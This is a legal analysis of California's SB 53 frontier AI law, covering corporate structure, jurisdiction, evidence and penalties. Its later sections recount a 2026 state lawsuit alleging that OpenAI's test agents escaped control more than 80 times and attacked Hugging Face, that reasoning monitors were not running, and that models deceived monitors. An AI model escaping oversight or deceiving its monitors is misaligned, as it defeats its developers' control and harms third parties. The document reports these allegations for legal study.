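The subsidiary owes the duty. It is a frontier developer because it trained the model, and a large one because of its parent's revenue. The parent is not a frontier developer, because owning a company that trains a model is different from training one. The subsidiary's sister companies are not frontier developers either, so they owe nothing themselves, although their revenue counts toward the total that determines whether the subsidiary is large.

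This division of roles leaves gaps in the law's coverage. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk from "its frontier models". If the subsidiary is the developer but the parent's chief executive made such a statement, the Attorney General would have to show that the executive was speaking for the subsidiary, or sue under a more general law.

The company that owes the release report is harder to identify. Suppose the subsidiary gives the finished model to its parent, which sells access to it. The report is due on release to a third party, and the act does not specify whether a parent counts as one. If it does, the subsidiary owes the report when it hands the model over. If it doesn't, then on a literal reading no one owes a report, because the handover is internal and the parent that later sells access is not a frontier developer. A court would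 probably avoid this result by treating the parent as releasing the model on the subsidiary's behalf, especially since courts must construe the act liberally.

### Training split between two affiliates

In another group, one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. Its sister company then trains that model further with 4 × 10^25. Each stage is below the 10^26 threshold, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26.

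The answer would be easy if a single company had done both stages. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any further training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the total would pass the threshold halfway through the second stage. The company would become a frontier developer then, or earlier if it had planned both from the start.

When two companies are involved, the model still crosses the computing-power threshold, but it is less clear that either company does. The affiliate rule doesn't resolve this, because it combines revenue and doesn't address computing power.

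The state could argue that the second company has crossed the threshold. The rule counts "the original training run" without specifying who must have done it, and a "preceding foundation model" could be another company's. On this reading, the first company's 8 × 10^25 operations count toward the second company's total. The first company stays below the threshold because it used no more than that and had no plan to.

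The definition of a frontier developer weighs against the state's reading, because it requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the second company used only 4 × 10^25 operations. The state's reading would also cover far more companies than legislators seem to have wanted. A five-person startup would become a frontier developer if it downloaded a model that someone else had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adjusted it with 10^22. In the act's findings, the Legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

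The law is probably best read as counting only the computing power each company used itself. If the two sister companies acted independently, neither is a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model. Such independence is uncommon within a corporate group, where somebody usually plans both stages. A company that planned and directed all the training could be said to have used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations, with its affiliates doing the work for it. The state would then need evidence of who directed the training.

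### When a parent acts for itself

The best-known American case on this kind of evidence is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal government wanted CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods, to help pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that a CPC subsidiary had owned. Federal law made anyone who had "operated" such a facility liable.

Justice Souter, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that controlling the subsidiary did not by itself make CPC liable. CPC would be liable if it had operated the plant itself, by managing or directing work related to the pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about environmental compliance. An owner's ordinary supervision, such as monitoring the subsidiary's performance, overseeing its budget and setting general policies, doesn't count as operating the plant.

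Souter said courts should presume that people who hold positions in both a parent and its subsidiary are acting for the subsidiary when they do its business. But one CPC manager had no position at the subsidiary, so the presumption could not cover him. He had played a large part in the plant's environmental affairs, and the court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine his role.

*Bestfoods* concerns a different law and does not bind a court interpreting SB 53, but it offers a useful comparison. SB 53 applies to whoever "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A parent whose board approves a $2 billion research budget is acting as an ordinary owner. But if the parent's chief scientist, who has no job at the subsidiary, chooses the data and the size of the run, then tells the engineers to start, the parent will find it much harder to deny that it initiated the training.

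To prove this, the state would want the record approving the run, the account that launched it, the employment contracts of the people involved, and any agreement between the companies about who does what. Messages showing who could have stopped the run would also help.

"Initiated" may cover more than "operated", since a person can initiate something by ordering others to do it. However, legislators probably included the word to cover unfinished runs, so a court might hesitate to apply it to everyone whose approval a run needed. Either way, more than one company can qualify. If a parent's executives start a run and a subsidiary's engineers carry it out, both may be frontier developers, and each would owe the duties separately.

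### When a court disregards the separation

California's alter ego doctrine works differently. The parent may have done nothing itself, but the court treats the two companies as one because keeping them separate would be unjust. The state would have to prove two things:

- **Unity of interest and ownership.** The companies are so closely merged that they have no real separate existence. Courts look for mixed funds, missing records, shared offices and staff, identical directors, too little capital and a subsidiary that serves as a mere shell.
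- **An inequitable result.** Treating the acts as the subsidiary's alone would produce an injustice, usually because someone has misused the corporate form.

No single factor decides whether a court will treat a parent and its subsidiary as one company under the alter ego doctrine, and many legitimate corporate groups share offices, directors and a bank. In *Sonora Diamond Corp. v. Superior Court* (2000), a California appeals court called the doctrine an extreme remedy that courts use sparingly, and held that difficulty in collecting a debt does not by itself make the result inequitable. California therefore could not hold a parent liable for a subsidiary's $1 million penalty just because the subsidiary has no money. The state's case would be much stronger if the parent had removed the subsidiary's money to avoid paying.

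A parent that initiated the training is itself a frontier developer, so from then on it must publish and follow a safety framework and make the required reports. The alter ego doctrine, by contrast, mainly makes a parent liable for what its subsidiary already owes. That helps the state collect a penalty but is poorly suited to getting a safety framework written.

If the subsidiary is English, the parties may also dispute whose law applies, because American courts often use the law of the place where a company was incorporated. English law is stricter about when a court can disregard a company's separate legal status. In *Prest v Petrodel Resources* (2013), Lord Sumption limited this largely to cases where people use a company they control to evade an obligation they already have.

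### What "Google DeepMind" refers to

Google DeepMind is the name of a part of Google's business rather than a single company. Fortune (2025) describes it as the Google division responsible for the Gemini models. The main British company is DeepMind Technologies Limited. *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, its entry in Britain's official company register, Companies House, lists an incorporation date of September 23, 2010, and a registered office at 5 New Street Square, London.

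After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. If they had succeeded, SB 53 might have applied to a separate London developer with its own board. Google's revenue would then have counted toward the law's revenue threshold only if Google still controlled that developer.

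Google, by contrast, merged DeepMind in April 2023 with Google Brain, its own AI research team, which was based mainly in California. The merger combined the teams but not the companies that employed them. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 says the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company".

Those accounts show that the British company had a turnover of £1,325 million in 2024, all of it payment for research and development from other companies in Alphabet's group. It records staff costs of £1,012 million, but other Alphabet companies employ the staff. The accounts don't identify the London researchers' employer, though Google UK Limited is a likely candidate.

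The company has almost no hardware. It has written down the £709,000 it once spent on information technology to zero, and its furniture and fittings were worth £176,000. It used 7.4 million kWh of energy in 2024, mostly in offices. Meta's data center in Sarpy County, Nebraska, would use that much in under four days at full power, but it would have to run for far longer to pass SB 53's threshold. So the British company cannot have trained a frontier model on its own computers. Its energy figures leave out data centers that other companies run, so they don't show whether its researchers used Google's.

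Google DeepMind (2026) reported in a July model card that it trained a robotics model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash on Tensor Processing Units, the chips that Google designs for itself. The card does not identify the data center. Epoch AI's records suggest sites in Nebraska and north of London, but only speculatively.

DeepMind Holdings Limited, also British, is above DeepMind Technologies in the corporate chain. Google LLC is higher up and has promised to support the company financially, and Alphabet Inc. is at the top. Google LLC and Alphabet are both in Mountain View, California.

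### Which of these companies trains Gemini

Google does not publish how many operations it uses to train Gemini, but its hardware can perform more than 10^26 operations within weeks, so it has almost certainly trained a frontier model. Google LLC is the company in the group most likely to be the frontier developer.

The British accounts support this. DeepMind Technologies sells research services to other group companies for a fee that includes a margin, as a contractor normally would, and in 2024 its turnover was about 19% higher than its administrative expenses. DeepMind says these companies receive the research as the work is done. Its balance sheet lists no models or other intellectual property apart from £1.2 million of goodwill, although this is weak evidence because the company records research costs as expenses rather than assets.

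Google's public documents also point to California. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, refers throughout to Google's models, security systems and employees. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the research organization GovAI, earlier versions said "Google DeepMind" instead of "Google". The change is consistent with Google LLC accepting responsibility, but the framework never names a legal entity, so "Google" could mean Google LLC or the whole business.

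The main argument for also treating DeepMind Technologies as a frontier developer is that SB 53 does not exempt contractors. If London researchers planned and started a training run as part of the services that DeepMind Technologies sells, that company arguably initiated the training. But another company employs the researchers, so the state would have to decide whether they were acting for their employer, for DeepMind Technologies, or for Google LLC.

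Senior people's titles do little to show which company owes the duty. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) calls Koray Kavukcuoglu the "DeepMind chief", but that title doesn't show which company he acts for when he approves a run. The 2024 accounts list Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan as the two directors of DeepMind Technologies, the British company. Neither is a founder of the laboratory, so it would be difficult to use board membership to argue that the founders act for that company.

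Alphabet is probably not a frontier developer. Sundar Pichai has been chief executive of both Google and Alphabet since 2019. If he approved a Gemini training run, a court following *Bestfoods* would presume he was acting for Google. The state would gain little by challenging that presumption, since both companies are in Mountain View.

Alter ego arguments are unlikely to matter either. DeepMind Technologies shares staff with the group and puts its cash into a common pool, but it records what other companies owe it and has audited accounts. Its net assets at the end of 2024 were £556 million, enough to pay SB 53's maximum penalty hundreds of times over.

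### SB 53's duties at Google

If Google LLC trained Gemini, it owes every duty that SB 53 places on a large frontier developer for that model. The London operation then matters mostly because Google LLC might comply with the act or violate it there. DeepMind Technologies and the other British companies have no clear duty under the act, but that would change if one of them trained a frontier model for itself.

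A large frontier developer has to publish its framework on "its internet website". Google DeepMind publishes every version of its framework on its own website, and Google (2026) calls the framework "our latest Frontier Safety Framework" in its report on responsible AI. The division's site very probably counts as Google LLC's. If DeepMind Technologies also owed a framework, the same document might serve both companies, as long as it covered the British company's models and that company followed it too.

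The GovAI researcher notes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have a separate framework for SB 53. The act does not require one, but Google's document mentions SB 53 only in a link to Anthropic's version and does not identify which company promises to comply. The Attorney General would have to establish which company made that promise before suing over a breach.

A model card can serve as the transparency report due at release if it contains the required information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) show the form of Google's documents, although both date from November 2025, before the act took effect. Google LLC owes a transparency report for each new frontier model. An Irish Google company may hold the contract with a European customer, but it did not train the model and owes no report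 of its own.

The status of releases within Alphabet is less clear. Google's framework treats a release to "entities outside of Google" as external. Isomorphic Labs, a London drug discovery company, belongs to Alphabet but is not part of Google. If Google gave it a new frontier model before anyone else, the release would be external under that wording. Whether it would also be a deployment under SB 53 depends on whether an affiliate counts as a third party.

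Google LLC must send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Google's framework describes internal deployment as release to "Google employees", without distinguishing between California and London, so Google would struggle to argue that a London team's use was another company's. The state treats the summaries as confidential, so outsiders can't check which company sends them.

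Suppose a safety researcher in London discovers a critical safety incident on March 1 and tells managers in Mountain View on March 10. The 15-day reporting deadline is March 16 if the researcher's knowledge counts as Google LLC's, and March 25 if Google LLC discovered the incident only when the managers were told. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its agents learn in the course of their work, which favors the earlier date. If another company in the group formally employs the researcher, Google can argue for the later date, but a prudent company would not rely on that argument.

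The act's protection for safety staff covers an "employee" and puts the duty on the frontier developer. Staff whom Google LLC employs in California work for the company that owes the duty. London staff work for a different company, which may not be a frontier developer, and California labor law may not cover them anyway. DeepMind Technologies has no employees for the act to protect.

The table assumes that Google LLC trained the model and that DeepMind Technologies contributed research.

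| SB 53 duty | Google LLC, California | DeepMind Technologies, London |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Owes it | Uncertain; a shared document may be enough |
| Comply with the framework | Owes it, including for work in London | Uncertain |
| Publish a report on release | Owes it; uncertain for releases to other Alphabet companies | Uncertain; probably only if it also releases the model |
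| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Owes them, probably including use in London | Uncertain |
| Report incidents within 15 days | Owes it; London staff's knowledge probably starts the clock | Uncertain |
| Warn an authority within 24 hours | Owes it; the right authority may be British | Uncertain |
| Make no false statements | Owes it for anyone speaking on its behalf | Uncertain |
| Do not punish or silence safety staff | Owes it to its own staff; uncertain for London staff | Has no staff of its own |

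Wherever the British company's status is "uncertain," the answer depends on whether it trained the model or initiated the training. If it did either, it would be a large frontier developer because of Alphabet's revenue, and it would owe the duties itself. Suppose DeepMind Technologies decided to train a model for its own use, and its researchers ran the job at Google's data center in Waltham Cross, north of London. Google LLC would own the chips but might have no part in the training. California would then be trying to regulate a British company for decisions made in Britain, which is about as difficult as regulating a developer run entirely from Austin. It would also need a court with jurisdiction over that company.

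### What British law requires in London

Britain had no equivalent of SB 53 at the end of 2025. The government had said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill. This may have changed since then.

The AI Security Institute, a government research body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, require changes or stop a release. Google DeepMind gives it access voluntarily, and in December 2025 the two agreed to do more research together. If DeepMind withdrew, it would lose some goodwill but would not break the law.

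General laws apply to the London operation. Company law requires DeepMind Technologies to file accounts. Employment law protects London workers who report dangers to health or safety in the public interest, whether or not California's protections reach them. Data protection law covers personal information, including any in training data.

British regulators also have to work out which organization owes a duty. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app. The Commissioner ruled against the trust because it was responsible for deciding how the records were used, while DeepMind had only processed them on its behalf.

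Voluntary promises cover some of what the law does not. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and risks. On April 9, 2025, Fortune reported that Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available to users. A spokesperson had said a week earlier that the card was "forthcoming". Neither Britain nor California could then penalize the delay. If Google released a new frontier model today without the required report, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, most likely from Google LLC in Mountain View.

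## Enforcing a rule from California

Suppose Google LLC released a frontier model without the required report. To collect a penalty, California's Attorney General would need a court with jurisdiction over the company, evidence of the violation, a court order and assets to collect from. The location of the chips has little effect on jurisdiction but can make evidence harder to get.

### Companies at home in California

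Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits this power, so California courts do not have it over every company. If a company is at home in California, the state's courts have general jurisdiction over it and can hear claims about its conduct anywhere.

In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), 22 residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker Daimler in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military government kidnap, torture and kill workers. Another subsidiary sold Daimler's cars in the United States, and California accounted for 2.4% of the group's worldwide sales. The Supreme Court held that the California court could not hear the case against Daimler. A company is normally at home, and so open to suit over any claim, only where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of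 business. Otherwise, people could sue a large multinational over anything in every place where it sold its products.

In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center," the place from which its officers direct and coordinate the business. Hertz earned about 19% of its revenue in California, but its managers ran the company from New Jersey, so the Court chose New Jersey. Although the case was about which lawsuits federal courts may hear, courts use the same test for personal jurisdiction.

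California courts can hear claims against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI over work in Texas, Tennessee or Norway if senior managers actually run those companies from their California headquarters. A developer based in Austin and incorporated in Delaware is not legally "at home" in California, even if half its customers live there.

Each company in a group has its own home, so Google LLC's headquarters in Mountain View does not make DeepMind Technologies, a British company, at home in California. In Daimler's case, the Ninth Circuit had treated the American distributor's business in California as Daimler's own because the distributor did important work for it. The Supreme Court objected that nearly every subsidiary does important work for its parent, so this test would almost always be met. The same objection applies when a state tries to claim jurisdiction over a subsidiary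 because of its parent's location.

California could still argue that DeepMind Technologies' nerve center is Mountain View, if its directors merely signed what executives there had decided. Courts would want strong evidence of this, since parent companies normally supervise their subsidiaries. California could also invoke the alter ego doctrine, but the British subsidiary's audited accounts and ample funds make that unlikely to succeed.

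### Claims linked to business in California

Under specific jurisdiction, a company that is not at home in California can still face claims there that arise from its dealings with the state or relate closely to them.

*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) concerned a woman who died in Montana when a tire on her Ford Explorer failed. Ford had built the car in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington State, so it argued that nothing it did in Montana had caused the accident. The Supreme Court let the case proceed in Montana because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model there. The claim had to relate to Ford's business in the state, but that business didn't have to have caused the accident.

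*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) applied specific jurisdiction to an online company. Brandon Briskin used his phone in California to buy sportswear from a Californian shop. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, had put tracking software on his phone and used his data to build a profile of him. The Ninth Circuit ruled ten to one that he could sue Shopify in California. It rejected Shopify's argument that a company operating nationwide must single out the state before people can sue it there.

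A Paris laboratory that sells subscriptions to Californians is in a similar position to Shopify. A claim that it released a model to them without the report SB 53 requires would relate directly to those sales, but a claim that it retaliated against a safety researcher in Paris would have little to do with its Californian customers. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017). Bristol-Myers Squibb sold a great deal of its blood thinner Plavix in California and had laboratories there, but people from other states who had not bought, taken or been harmed by the drug in California could not sue the company there.

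DeepMind Technologies sells research to other companies in its group, one of which is probably Google LLC in California. A contract with a Californian company does not by itself give the state's courts jurisdiction over the other party. The Attorney General would have a better case if the British company had negotiated the work in Mountain View, sent the model there and then breached a duty connected with that model. In most cases, suing Google LLC would be simpler.

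### Getting evidence from another state

California's Attorney General can demand documents and testimony with an investigative subpoena before filing a lawsuit. He does not have to prove a violation first, but the investigation must be within his authority and the demands must be reasonably relevant and specific. If a company refuses, he can ask a superior court to order it to comply, and disobeying that order is contempt of court.

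A company must usually produce the records it controls, wherever it keeps them. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, issued by the Alabama Attorney General's Office over the July attack on Hugging Face, orders OpenAI to hand over documents "without regard to the physical location of those Documents". Its 16 requests include the names of everyone who was involved in the model testing or had raised safety concerns about such testing. If OpenAI resisted, Alabama would need an Alabama court with power over the company or help from a California court, while California could go directly to a court in the city where OpenAI has its headquarters.

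OpenAI does not control every record at a site it rents. From San Francisco, OpenAI can retrieve its training logs and messages at Abilene, but Oracle or the building's operator may hold the power and entry records. If that company is outside California and not part of the lawsuit, California would normally ask a Texas court to subpoena the records.

American courts can also order a party to produce records held abroad. In a 1987 case over a plane crash in Iowa, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs did not first have to request evidence from two French manufacturers through an international treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention. It did tell judges to consider the foreign country's interests and the burden on the company. A California court could therefore order Google LLC to produce records held in London that the company has a right to obtain. If Google objected that British data protection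 law restricts the transfer of personal information, the judge would have to weigh that objection.

California's inspectors have no official authority in Texas. They cannot enter a data center there without permission, even with a California search warrant. Texas could help by sending its own officials or getting a warrant from a Texas judge, but it doesn't have to. SB 53 doesn't give California the power to inspect data centers, even within its own borders.

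If the state sues, California's rules for civil cases also let it demand to inspect property that the developer controls, which can include property in another state. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, so a court could order it to admit the state's experts or face sanctions. OpenAI may not have the right to admit experts to a building that another company runs. But an investigator studying a training run would usually learn more from the logs than from inspecting the chips.

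### Ordering a company to act

An injunction is a court order that requires a person or company to do something or stop doing it, and it can cover what they do outside the court's territory. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the Supreme Court held that a federal court in Texas could order Sidney Steele of San Antonio to stop putting the Bulova name on watches he assembled in Mexico City, because the court had power over him.

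A San Francisco judge could similarly order OpenAI to stop an unsafe test on computers in Texas. OpenAI's engineers could stop it remotely, and if they didn't, the court could fine the company for contempt until it complied, without sending anyone to the data center.

The order would still need a valid legal basis. Steele had broken federal trademark law, and Congress can extend its laws abroad in ways that a state cannot. If California law did not cover the test in Texas, the judge could not make it illegal by issuing an injunction.

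An injunction would also be harder to use against the company that owns the chips. A court can punish outsiders who knowingly help a defendant disobey, but only if it has jurisdiction over them too. If OpenAI refused to stop a run and California wanted the building's operator to cut the electricity, the state might have to ask a Texas court to order it.

### SB 53's penalties

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets SB 53's civil penalties. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

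- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to report an incident; or
- breaks its own safety framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and they don't apply to smaller frontier developers. Staff who suffer retaliation for raising concerns can bring their own cases.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so anyone else has to persuade the Attorney General to act. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint of this kind in September. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including on the danger of losing control of a model.

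The section does not specify how to count violations. A report that is 30 days late might be one violation or 30, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $30 million. The section also authorizes only monetary penalties, not an order to publish the missing report. The Attorney General could try to get that order under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats breaking another law as an unlawful business practice. He might even try this against a smaller frontier developer, which would argue that legislators deliberately spared smaller companies.

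The Unfair Competition Law also lets private parties who have lost money or property sue for an injunction, but they cannot collect civil penalties. Four nonprofit groups used the law to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco in November. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies cannot control the systems they are building. They sued only Google LLC from Google's group, so they do not need a California court to have jurisdiction over a British company.

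### Collecting from a company elsewhere

California could collect a penalty from Google or OpenAI by taking money from a bank account or claiming other property in the state. It would need help from other courts only if the developer kept its assets elsewhere.

The Constitution generally requires states to enforce each other's money judgments, but an old exception covers penalties. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance Co.* (1888), Wisconsin had won a penalty in its own courts against a New Orleans insurer that did business in the state without filing a yearly financial statement. Wisconsin asked the Supreme Court to help collect the penalty, and the Court refused because courts do not enforce another state's penal laws. In 1935 the Court required states to enforce each other's tax judgments but left the question of penalties open. A Texas court might therefore decline to collect an SB 53 penalty,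 which is also for failing to file or publish something.

English courts do not enforce foreign penalties either, and they may also refuse to enforce awards of compensation. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), people exposed to asbestos had won damages against an English company in a Texas federal court. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the award because having subsidiaries in the United States did not make the company itself present there.

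If Californian customers or an app store in the state owed a foreign laboratory money, the Attorney General could still try to collect from those payments. A laboratory that gave its model away would have no such payments to collect from.

The table assumes that SB 53 validly covers the conduct and that each company is a large frontier developer.

| Company | Court's power | Evidence | Collecting a penalty |
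|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco developer, chips in Texas | Any claim | Must produce the records it controls; Texas courts may have to help with others | From assets in California |
| Austin developer with Californian customers | Claims related to its Californian business | Must produce the records it controls if the court has power over it | From payments due in California; Texas may refuse to help |
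| London subsidiary of a Californian parent | Doubtful unless its own dealings with California gave rise to the claim | Often available through the parent | From its own assets in California, if any; England would refuse to help |
| Paris developer with no connection to California | None | Only what it or others volunteer | None |

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. The named defendants were the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. Bonta also sued up to 100 unnamed defendants, a standard way to allow for adding others later. Both OpenAI organizations have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the court has general jurisdiction over them regardless of where the agents ran.

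The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards from experimental models while training and testing them. OpenAI had told the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. But according to the state, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

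The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) compiled a more detailed timeline, partly from OpenAI's disclosures. Agents began using an unauthorized message board on May 12. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on the tests involved in the attack.

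The group opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, so it is not a neutral observer. But OpenAI's admission about the monitors is strong evidence that its monitoring failed. It is harder to prove that managers in San Francisco knew the test was dangerous and went ahead anyway. The state needs internal messages and approvals to show that.

The first of the state's two claims is **unfair competition**. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards and that testing the models without those safeguards was itself unlawful. An argument about location is weaker against the deception allegation, because if OpenAI wrote and published its assurances in San Francisco, the allegedly unlawful act happened there. Oracle's defense from the overtime case would be more effective against the testing allegation.

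The second claim is **public nuisance**, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the community. It traditionally covered things like blocked roads and polluted water, but California courts have also applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet, including many in California. OpenAI can respond that a risk of future attacks is too uncertain to be a nuisance, and that its best-known attack was on a single company.

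Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Bonta is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000 in penalties.

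Courts can count violations by the number of misleading messages. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. A case over statements to millions of users could therefore cost a developer far more than a single SB 53 penalty.

### Why the state did not use SB 53

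Pho reported in September that the state considered the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. The act's history helps explain why. Before passing it, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack, and nothing suggests that the damage was close to $1 billion.

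Bonta now alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He could argue that some of OpenAI's incidents fit the act's category for models that deceive their developer, but he would have to show that they meet its other conditions too.

The state may also be relying on general law because OpenAI has two safety documents. Headwaters Wire reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. But in May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer document is weaker and largely covers models released to outsiders, while the older one also covers internal use. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking the framework it adopted under the act. If only the newer document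 counts as that framework, the state has to use another law to enforce promises in the older one. The state could also argue that the newer framework is inadequate, because SB 53 requires frameworks to address the risks of internal use.

### The dispute over subpoenas

Bonta had opened a formal investigation before suing, described in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Headwaters Wire dates the subpoena to September 30. Bonta's office says OpenAI responded to its demands with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

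This is the state's account, and a court has yet to decide whether OpenAI withheld anything it had to produce. Companies often negotiate over broad subpoenas, and the state sued less than seven weeks after the September 30 subpoena. Even so, the dispute shows that a company's headquarters in California guarantees the state a court to sue in but not quick access to records. Now that Bonta has sued, he can also question witnesses under oath and demand written answers.

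OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General's Office. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) gives his argument some support, reporting that the evaluation group METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor test models, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be unlawful, and other companies' similar practices would not excuse a false claim that OpenAI's oversight was constant.

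### The agreement with OpenAI

Bonta has leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over its competitors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have special powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI's, as the Associated Press noted in *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, it needed them not to object. They secured 20 concessions in October 2025, according to Not For Private Gain.

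Under these agreements, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees those decisions and can stop a model's release. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission and give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

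These commitments cover safety decisions about models in Texas as well as in California. Because OpenAI agreed to the terms, the state does not have to show that a training run passed 10^26 operations or that legislators meant a statute to apply outside California. When he announced the agreement, Bonta also said that OpenAI had committed to staying in California, which would keep it within the general jurisdiction of the state's courts.

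The agreement has had some effect. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that the company had not resisted. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the business. It also noted in September that OpenAI had not appointed a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, although the deadline was about a month away.

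Neither claim in Bonta's November suit is for breach of this agreement, so he may still be able to sue for that. He has no comparable agreement with Google or Meta, which were never nonprofits and so did not need his approval to become businesses.

### What the headquarters adds

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, including suicides and addiction among children. Florida relies on its own consumer protection and nuisance laws, much as California relies on its own. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman. It lists San Francisco as all five companies' principal place of business and California as Altman's home.

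Florida therefore has to rely on specific jurisdiction. The state points to millions of ChatGPT users there, tens of thousands of them under 13, and millions of dollars in yearly revenue. Under *Ford*, these contacts are a strong basis for jurisdiction in a case about harm that ChatGPT did to Floridians.

Florida also needs a separate basis for jurisdiction over each defendant. It can easily connect the company that manages ChatGPT subscriptions with users in Florida. The connection is weaker for OpenAI Holdings, which the state says owns the technology, and for OpenAI Global, which it says benefits as the subscription company's parent. Florida alleges that Altman personally directed conduct that affected its residents. A California court would not need these connections, because all six defendants are at home there.

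The difference would matter more if Florida sued over the July attack. The agents used experimental models, and OpenAI's sales of ChatGPT in Florida have little to do with how it tested those models. Florida would need another link, such as an attack on a computer in the state or a false safety claim that misled Floridians. California's courts could hear the case without such a link, but the state would still have to show that its law covers the conduct.

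Other states can also investigate the attack, and 15 of them have jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. But they may need California's help to get evidence or money. If Florida won a penalty and OpenAI refused to pay, Florida might have to ask a California court to collect it. That court could refuse for the same reason a Texas court might refuse to collect a penalty for California.

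## Testing the ways a developer could fall outside the rules

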